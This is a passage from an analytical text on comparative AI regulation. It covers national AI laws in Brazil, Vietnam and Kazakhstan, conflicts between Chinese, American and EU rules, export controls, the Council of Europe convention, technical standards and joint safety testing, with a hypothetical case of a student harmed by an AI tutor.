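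While the bill modeled on foreign rules has been pending, Brazilian institutions have written rules of their own. The council that governs the courts requires them to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. Since August 2026, a resolution of the Federal Council of Medicine has prohibited AI systems from giving patients diagnoses or treatment decisions directly. These rules cover only courts and medical practice, where the institutions already had authority, so an AI homework tutor would probably fall outside both.

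### Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Vietnam and Kazakhstan moved faster than Brazil. Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, gives existing systems in health, education and finance extra time to comply, and sets up a national fund to develop AI.

The risk levels in Vietnam's law look European, but Vietnam also had a regional model. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to which Vietnam belongs, published a guide in 2024 that also uses three levels. The guide's seven principles resemble the OECD's. The law's wording alone would not show which of these texts its drafters followed.

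Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its bans on manipulative systems and social scoring closely resemble Article 5 of the AI Act, but its plans for a national AI platform run under state direction have no equivalent in the Act. European courts do not enforce Kazakhstan's bans, and a ban on social scoring protects people from their own government only if a judge can enforce it against that government.

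### Poor fit, weak enforcement and little say

Okolo and Raji write about what they call the Global Majority, meaning countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalisation. They collect three complaints about these countries copying European rules: the rules may not suit local conditions, the countries may be unable to enforce them, and their people had little part in writing them.

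The African Union's 2024 AI strategy covers risks that a European template can miss. It identifies environmental risks, risks from AI systems themselves, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. Okolo and Raji connect the environmental risks to the continent's experience of pollution from mining and oil, often by foreign companies. The strategy includes electronic waste and data centres' use of water, neither of which affects whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act. It fits African conditions better, but it is not binding, so it has not yet protected anyone.

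Weak enforcement is a more serious problem for a small country. The EU's AI Office has only a small team to evaluate models, and few governments could match it. A copied duty to evaluate models would achieve little in a country where nobody could interpret the evaluations. Copying also reproduces the gaps in the original. If D adopted the AI Act word for word, its law would do as little about the student's tutor as the EU's does.

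The complaint about participation is strongest for international texts. Five Latin American countries helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, but no African country did. The complaint is weaker for national laws. Brazil's Congress, for example, can change or reject foreign rules, and so far it has changed them a good deal.

Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, object to treating the spread of EU rules as proof of their merit. They argue that seemingly voluntary agreement is often "compelled imitation", which companies and governments accept for fear of exclusion from the European market. They are right that popularity does not make a rule legitimate. Under Bradford's five conditions for the Brussels Effect, companies would adopt a foolish rule as readily as a wise one if the market were large enough. But Mei and Broyde's main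 examples are companies, Meta and Google, which changed their practices to avoid fines. A parliament that copies a law under economic pressure has still debated and passed it, and voters can replace its members. Whether that is enough to make the law legitimate depends on how much choice the pressure left.

### What a small country gains

The reply to these critics is that a country like D has little chance of writing its own rules for developers. In the invented figures used earlier, D's market was worth 30 to the developer and complying with a rule on training would cost 80, so the developer would leave. Suppose instead that the developer already follows the same rule for the EU and sells one model everywhere. Complying in D might then cost only 5, for translation and paperwork, and the developer would stay.

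A copied law would also entitle D's regulator to the same documents that Europeans receive, at little cost to the developer. Companies' voluntary adoption does not provide this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports an argument by Christoph that a company can supply the same model to every market but full documentation only to Europeans, because varying the documents costs little. Without a law, people in D might get the safer model but have no way to check it.

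This advantage shrinks with each change D makes to suit local conditions. Brazil may be large enough to demand payment for training data, but D is not. A small country therefore has to choose, for each duty, between a rule that suits local conditions and one that a foreign developer will follow. It makes sense for D to copy foreign rules closely for duties that concern the model or its documentation, and to write its own rules for schools, age limits and advertising, which its authorities can supervise themselves.

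Chile has had some success with the local approach. Its consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, and the industry at first resisted. A Chilean expert told the mapping researchers that chatbots on commercial websites there now identify themselves as AI. Companies did this without a statute, but it was a cheap change to a screen, and a recommendation would be unlikely to persuade a developer to retrain a model.

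D could also rely on the EU's enforcement. If it collected incident reports in the same categories as the EU's Code of Practice, it could pass them to the AI Office, which can investigate the developer and demand changes. But the Office would decide which of D's problems deserved attention.

### Whether the EU's window is closing

Some observers think the EU is losing its influence over other countries' AI laws. According to the mapping study, Leicht argues that repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement have weakened the AI Act. He adds that EU technology rules once spread because few people paid attention to them, but that many people now pay attention to AI rules. Christoph thinks the EU can still shape frontier models, but only if it specifies its requirements early enough.

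The 2026 postponement delayed the high-risk rules, the part of the Act that other governments had copied most. A government that wants to copy them cannot yet see how they work, and its companies can ask why they should comply before European ones do. The duties on general-purpose models started on time, but only South Korea has anything similar in force.

So far there is little evidence that the EU's delay has stopped another country from legislating. The European Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and Vietnam passed its law three weeks later. Brazil's delays have domestic explanations. In Chile, universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed the revised bill, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. The EU's delay may have strengthened opponents in Brazil and Chile, but nobody has shown that it did.

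The history of the GDPR also suggests that it is too early to tell whether other countries will copy the AI Act. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, but India passed its own data protection law only in 2023 and then took more than two years to issue the rules that bring it into force. With a similar delay, copies of the AI Act could appear in the early 2030s.

Governments gain no reward for copying the AI Act, which is a bigger obstacle to its spread than the postponement. A country with adequate data protection law can receive data from Europe more easily, but copying the AI Act brings no comparable access. The country's companies must meet the EU's requirements on their European sales either way.

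Delay can also help a country that has not yet decided. Governments that copied the AI Act in 2024 or 2025 worked from a text that the EU has since amended. On 11 November 2026 Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for Brazil's bill, argued for flexible mechanisms that could keep up with the technology (Borges, 2026, *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*). If the Chamber votes in 2027, its members can work from the amended Act and see how the AI Office has used its enforcement powers in their first year.

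## Conflicting national rules and attempts to align them

Even governments that borrow from each other's laws end up with different rules, and a developer with users in fifty countries has to deal with all of them. This is harder when the rules contradict each other than when they merely differ.

### Different rules and contradictory rules

Two rules contradict each other if one requires what the other forbids, but merely differ if a company can satisfy both with one product or procedure.

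Rules on disclosing training data differ but do not conflict. The EU's template for the public summary requires, among other things, the web domains from which the developer collected the most content. A California statute in force since January 2026 requires developers to disclose who owns the datasets, when the developer collected them and whether they include copyrighted or personal data. A developer subject to both rules can publish two documents about the same model. Deadlines for reporting incidents are even easier to reconcile. New York will require reports within 72 hours starting in January 2027 and California allows 15 days, so a developer that always reports within 72 hours meets both.

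Companies that offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values", and a 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee sets a test for this. The company keeps a bank of at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of them. According to Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, China and Vietnam apply the Communist Party's line on sensitive topics to foreign and domestic chatbots alike. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, as the Chinese rules require, would fail the American requirement.

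The developer can still obey both governments by selling one version in China and another in the United States, because their rules cover different users. This may not cost much. In a November 2025 experiment that Just Security describes, the media research lab Gazzetta found that DeepSeek's chatbot contained more information about labour organising in China than ChatGPT or Gemini did, but suppressed the subject more aggressively. Since the model had the information, its censorship must have come largely from later training or filters, which a company can change for each market. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions on censored subjects. The leading American developers have instead chosen not to offer their chatbots in mainland China.

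A contradiction is much worse when both laws cover the same act. In the Google case at the European Court of Human Rights, for example, American sanctions on the owner of a Russian television channel required Google to close the channel's account, and Russian courts fined Google for not restoring it. A separate Russian version of YouTube would not have helped, because the sanctions covered Google's dealings with the owner everywhere.

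| How the rules relate | Example | What a company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Same duty, different level | Incident reports within 72 hours or 15 days | Follow the stricter rule |
| Different duties that fit together | Two formats for disclosing training data | Do both |
| Contradictory duties for different users | Chinese content rules and American federal purchasing | Make two versions, or leave one market |
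| Contradictory duties for the same act | Google and the sanctioned channel | Break one law, or end the activity |

The student's tutor could easily fall into the last row. Suppose C requires its companies to delete children's conversations after thirty days, while D requires tutoring apps to keep them for a year so that investigators can find out what went wrong. Both laws would cover the same transcripts, so the firm could not comply with both. Such conflicts become more likely as more countries regulate foreign companies based on effects within their own borders.

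### American objections to the EU's rules

American officials and companies complain mostly about rules that merely differ from their own. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Nagrath (2026) makes the economic version of this complaint in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies.

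Nagrath argues from market share that American companies will bear most of the cost of complying. Of the twelve developers whose models have probably passed 10²⁵ operations in training, seven are American and one is European. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones receive 0.03%. American companies also risk fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, while Chinese rivals can use the money they save on compliance to catch up.

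The market share figures show that the companies that sell the most in Europe have the most compliance work there, as they would under any product rule. They do not show that the Act treats an American developer worse than a Chinese or French one with the same sales. Nagrath does not estimate the cost of compliance, so the size of the burden is unknown. Much of it is also still to come, since the high-risk rules will not apply before December 2027.

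The 7% ceiling applies to banned practices such as social scoring. The ceiling is 3% for the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to the seven American developers. Nagrath uses the example of Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and AI revenue running at about $13 billion a year. A 7% fine would be $19.7 billion, more than all of that AI revenue. A 3% fine would still be huge, at about $8.5 billion, or 65% of AI revenue. The point about diversified companies is fair, because Microsoft's ceiling rises with its sales of office software. But ceilings are a poor guide to actual fines. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which has a ceiling of 10%. The fine was about 0.3% of the parent company's 2024 revenue of $350 billion.

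The comparison with China is the weakest part of Nagrath's argument. By Nagrath's count, four of the twelve developers are neither American nor European, and any that supplies a model in the EU has the same duties as the others. Much of the compliance work is also the same however much a developer sells. If documentation and testing cost €10 million a year (an invented figure), a developer with €1 billion in European revenue would spend 1% of it on them, and one with €10 million would spend all of it. Nagrath also fears that Chinese companies will expand in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, but the AI Act does not generally bind American companies' sales there either.

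She could have made a better argument from enforcement. The Commission can rarely collect a fine from a company with no money in the EU, so a law that applies equally to everyone may cost some Chinese developers nothing.

### Tariff threats, visa bans and the EU's answer

The American government has acted against EU regulation as well as arguing against it, though so far mainly over older laws on platforms and competition. In December 2025 the State Department said it would refuse visas to five Europeans, according to Bahgat (2025), in *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner whom an American official called the "mastermind" of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The other four run organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation, and had no power to fine companies. Secretary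 of State Marco Rubio accused all five of leading efforts to make American platforms suppress American viewpoints. The government imposed the bans under immigration law and said it could add more names, according to TechRepublic's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans*.

The US Trade Representative had already named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in America, including the logistics group DHL, the software company SAP and Mistral AI, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Restrictions on Mistral would punish one of the few European developers of large models for laws it did not write.

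The dispute grew in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a letter from members of Congress who said that the DMA and DSA single out American companies, which the Commission has consistently denied. Two days later the Commission fined Google after finding that it favoured its own shopping and hotel services in search results and stopped app developers from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere. The US Trade Representative said the fine "creates uncertainty" for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026).

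Ingham's *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine* (2026) reports that on 24 July President Trump said he would "immediately initiate a 301 investigation" into the EU. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the Trade Representative investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs or other restrictions. The tariffs need not target the industry in dispute, so a fine on Google could lead to tariffs on European cars or wine. ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) welcomed the announcement. However, the United States investigated digital services taxes under the same section in 2019, then suspended its retaliation in favour of tax negotiations, which ITIF acknowledges have produced no results.

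Other American tariffs from the same months had different grounds. Trump announced tariffs on 60 trading partners in July over forced labour, and a November proposal covering the EU and 13 others concerned manufacturing overcapacity, according to EUalive's *U.S. proposes new Section 301 tariffs on EU and 13 other partners* (2026). The United States did press the EU on one law that bears on AI supply chains, the due diligence directive. The EU had already cut it back, but the United States said the cuts did not go far enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).

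The European Commission (2025) responded to the visa bans by asserting "the sovereign right to regulate economic activity" and saying that it applies its digital rules without discrimination. It promised to respond "swiftly and decisively" if necessary. Under a 2023 regulation, the EU can impose its own tariffs, restrict services or exclude companies from public contracts if a qualified majority of member states finds that another country is using trade measures to force a change in EU policy. Using these powers would be expensive, since Bloomberg's *US, EU Feuds on Digital Rules Set to Erupt in 2026* (2025) estimates that more than $400 billion in transatlantic digital trade is at stake.

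The charge of discrimination has some basis, since five of the first seven companies the DMA covered were American. But the law selects companies by size, and the other two were ByteDance, which is Chinese, and Booking, which is Dutch. The EU has also been less firm in practice than in its statements. It postponed the high-risk AI rules and narrowed the due diligence directive while US pressure was growing. European companies had also demanded both changes, so it is unclear how much that pressure contributed.

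### When the home state limits access

A home state can also affect people abroad by withholding technology. The American order of June 2026 withheld two models, and a rule of November 2026 withholds the chips that developers use to train and run models.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains an American export rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips had been renting them in data centres elsewhere. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that American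 export rules use to compare chips. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which is small by the standards of frontier training. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work between sites. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

This avoids the legal doubt that surrounded the June order, because shipping a chip is certainly an export. The rule also removed a January 2025 control on model weight exports that the government had never enforced.

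The Commerce Department's export office says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). As a result, a Malaysian company in Malaysia may need American permission before it serves a Chinese customer. The United States bases its claim to regulate on the origin of the chip, while the EU bases its claim on a sale or use in its own territory. Governments that accept one of these grounds and reject the other need a better reason than that they use the first themselves.

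The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters can be exempt. A Brazilian company training a model in Brazil may therefore have to wait for a licence that an American competitor there does not need.

Developers also set their own restrictions. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by entities in China, wherever those companies operate.

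The *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* from the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, includes restrictive export controls among the measures that can harm rights and entrench inequality. But under the wider view of human rights jurisdiction, a home state must prevent foreseeable harm that its companies cause abroad, and keeping a dangerous model off the market is one way to do that. Whether a restriction serves people abroad depends on its purpose and on the warning they get. The June order took effect without warning and affected both hospitals and spies.

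### National models and their costs for rights

Many governments have responded by paying for their own models. South Korea is supporting five consortia with computing power and staff. Brazil announced a $4 billion plan in 2024, with about $1 billion for state-owned technology companies. India is funding research into open models that can handle its many languages. In 2025, Thailand's science agency released Pathumma, a model it had trained to understand Thai culture, according to Just Security.

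A national model will not make a country independent. According to Just Security, Taiwanese companies make about 90% of advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, has 90% of the market for the lithography machines that chipmakers need. But a national model could solve several of the student's problems. If D had built the model behind his tutor, D's regulator could inspect the training, D's courts could seize the developer's assets, and the safeguards would probably work in D's language.

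It would also make D the builder, customer and regulator of the same product. In a country with independent courts and a free press, this is an ordinary conflict of interest, like that of a state-owned railway. In other countries it is more dangerous. Thailand punishes criticism of the monarchy, and a developer that follows Thai law will probably teach its model to avoid the subject. Russia and Belarus announced a joint plan in June 2025 for AI built on "fundamental and traditional values". A scientist working on Iran's national platform said the platform should keep running even if the country were cut off from the global internet. Once a government has a domestic chatbot, it gives up less by blocking foreign ones.

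Governments that invest in computing power and data collection can use them for surveillance as easily as for public services, and several of the governments spending most have weak privacy laws. Just Security recommends human rights impact assessments for governments and for the foreign companies that supply them. Those companies usually come from the United States, China or Europe, so their home countries could require the assessments by law.

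If a government instructs its developer to suppress a topic, the suppression counts as the state's own act under the rules on attribution. A citizen would then have a simpler human rights case against the government than against a foreign company, if a court were willing to hear it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation that includes the European Court of Human Rights, drafted the first AI treaty meant to be binding. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and states outside Europe can join. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025.

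Signing the Council of Europe's AI convention does not bind a state to carry it out. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. None had done so by March 2026. China took no part in the negotiations. The United States signed under President Biden, but President Trump's record makes ratification unlikely.

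States that ratify the convention must ensure that the AI activities of public authorities, and of companies acting for them, respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, provide remedies and tell people when they are dealing with a machine. For all other companies, each state declares whether it will apply the convention's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". This was a compromise between the EU, which wanted companies covered, and governments that did not. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

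The outcome for the student depends on the declarations. If A chose other measures, it could say that its consumer law was enough. The student could not complain to any international body under the convention, which relies on the parties' reports to each other. So far, the convention has achieved a common set of principles.

### Technical standards and mutual recognition

Standards can align companies' work even where laws differ. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and keeping records. An auditor can certify a company against it in any country. The certificate is evidence that a company manages AI in an orderly way, but it is little evidence that its products are safe, because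 the standard does not limit, for example, how often an AI tutor may give dangerous advice.

European standards have more legal force. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard, authorities presume that a system built to it complies with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. The bodies missed their first deadline of April 2025, and the Commission cited the missing standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. If the standards had been ready, other countries could have adopted them without copying the Act, and a firm like the one in C could have designed its product once.

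World trade rules encourage alignment by requiring governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. But the experts who write standards come mostly from companies that can afford to send them, and some of the questions are not technical. For example, a standard might set how much more often an exam-marking system may misjudge pupils with a foreign first language than other pupils. That is a decision about fairness, and a parliament is a better place to make it than a committee of engineers.

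Mutual recognition requires less of governments than adopting common rules, because each country keeps its own rules and agrees to accept tests carried out by approved laboratories in the other. The EU and the United States have had such an agreement for telecommunications equipment and some other products since 1998. The AI Act also lets foreign bodies assess high-risk AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU.

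Mutual recognition agreements would have little to cover yet, because most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves and no general-purpose model needs a certificate before sale in the EU. Twenty jurisdictions would also need 190 separate agreements for each to recognise all the others. California's SB 53 allows a simpler form of recognition, in which the state may accept a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to its own so that a developer need report only once.

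### Joint testing

Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024. China is not a member. The institutes have tested models together to see whether their results match and, if not, why.

In an exercise the network reported in 2025, the institutes put the same kinds of harmful request to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. When the institutes used another model to grade the answers, people still had to check its work. Test results from abroad may therefore not hold in a country's own language, and a small institute that can translate prompts and check answers can help a large one.

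Joint testing has produced better methods and some published results. It has no legal effect, so no member has to accept another's findings or act on them.

The second *International AI Safety Report* does something similar for the evidence as a whole. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise Bengio and colleagues. The published list of nominating governments includes China but not the United States, almost the reverse of the testing network's membership. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for governments that agree on little to take part.

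### The proposals of 2026

Finland and Norway proposed an international body in 2026 to monitor AI. The usual model for such proposals is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The inspectors can do this because states have signed agreements that let them in, and because uranium is scarce and measurable. Large clusters of chips are also measurable, and the American rule of November assumes that operators can add up the computing power they supply to each customer, but there is no comparable way to measure copies of published weights. An AI monitor could therefore track large training runs much more easily than the use of open models, and it would need the consent of the United States and China to track either.

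The British proposal is less demanding. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the United Kingdom will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

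The G20's advantage is that the United States, China, the EU, India and Brazil are all members. Its decisions require consensus and are not legally binding, so the compact would start out much like the OECD's principles. Disclosure would be the most useful part, if members agreed on what counts as an incident and whom to tell. A regulator in D could then learn of an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face from another government instead of from the news. Burnham would have a stronger case if Britain already had a law, but has indicated that international principles should come before an AI bill.

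### What separate rules cost and allow

Separate national rules burden small companies most. A large developer can employ lawyers in every market and spread the expense over a billion users, while the firm in C might have to choose between selling its tutor in D and selling it in D's neighbour. Small countries are also at a disadvantage, because a market with unusual rules and few customers gets products late or not at all. Contradictory rules are worse for everyone, because no single product can comply with both, however much the developer spends.

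One argument against aligning AI rules now is that nobody yet knows which ones work. If the EU and South Korea apply their different tests for the riskiest models for a few years, regulators can see which test identifies the models that cause problems. A single global rule adopted in 2024 would have locked in whatever its drafters believed then. Other regulators have already learned something about orders and negotiation from the different ways the Italian and Korean authorities handled DeepSeek.

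Alignment also raises the question of whose rules would become the common ones. Risse argues that rules that serve human rights need enforcement power, control over the technology and a real commitment to rights, and that China, the United States and the EU each have at most two of these. Countries that follow one of them take on its weakness. On that argument, aligning the world with the strongest bloc would be worse than leaving some disagreement in place. The clearest case would be uniform rules on what a chatbot may say about politics, since several of the governments that would have to agree punish dissent.

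Much of the present variation, however, protects no local value. New York and California set different deadlines for reporting the same accident, which makes nobody in either state freer. A shared form would save work without taking a decision away from any parliament. Test methods are nearly as easy to share, although deciding which answers count as harmful can bring local values back in. Countries would argue little over advice on extreme dieting but more over advice to teenagers about contraception. A common test of the tutor's dieting advice, run in each country's language, would have helped the student, and D could still have set its own minimum age for using the tutor.
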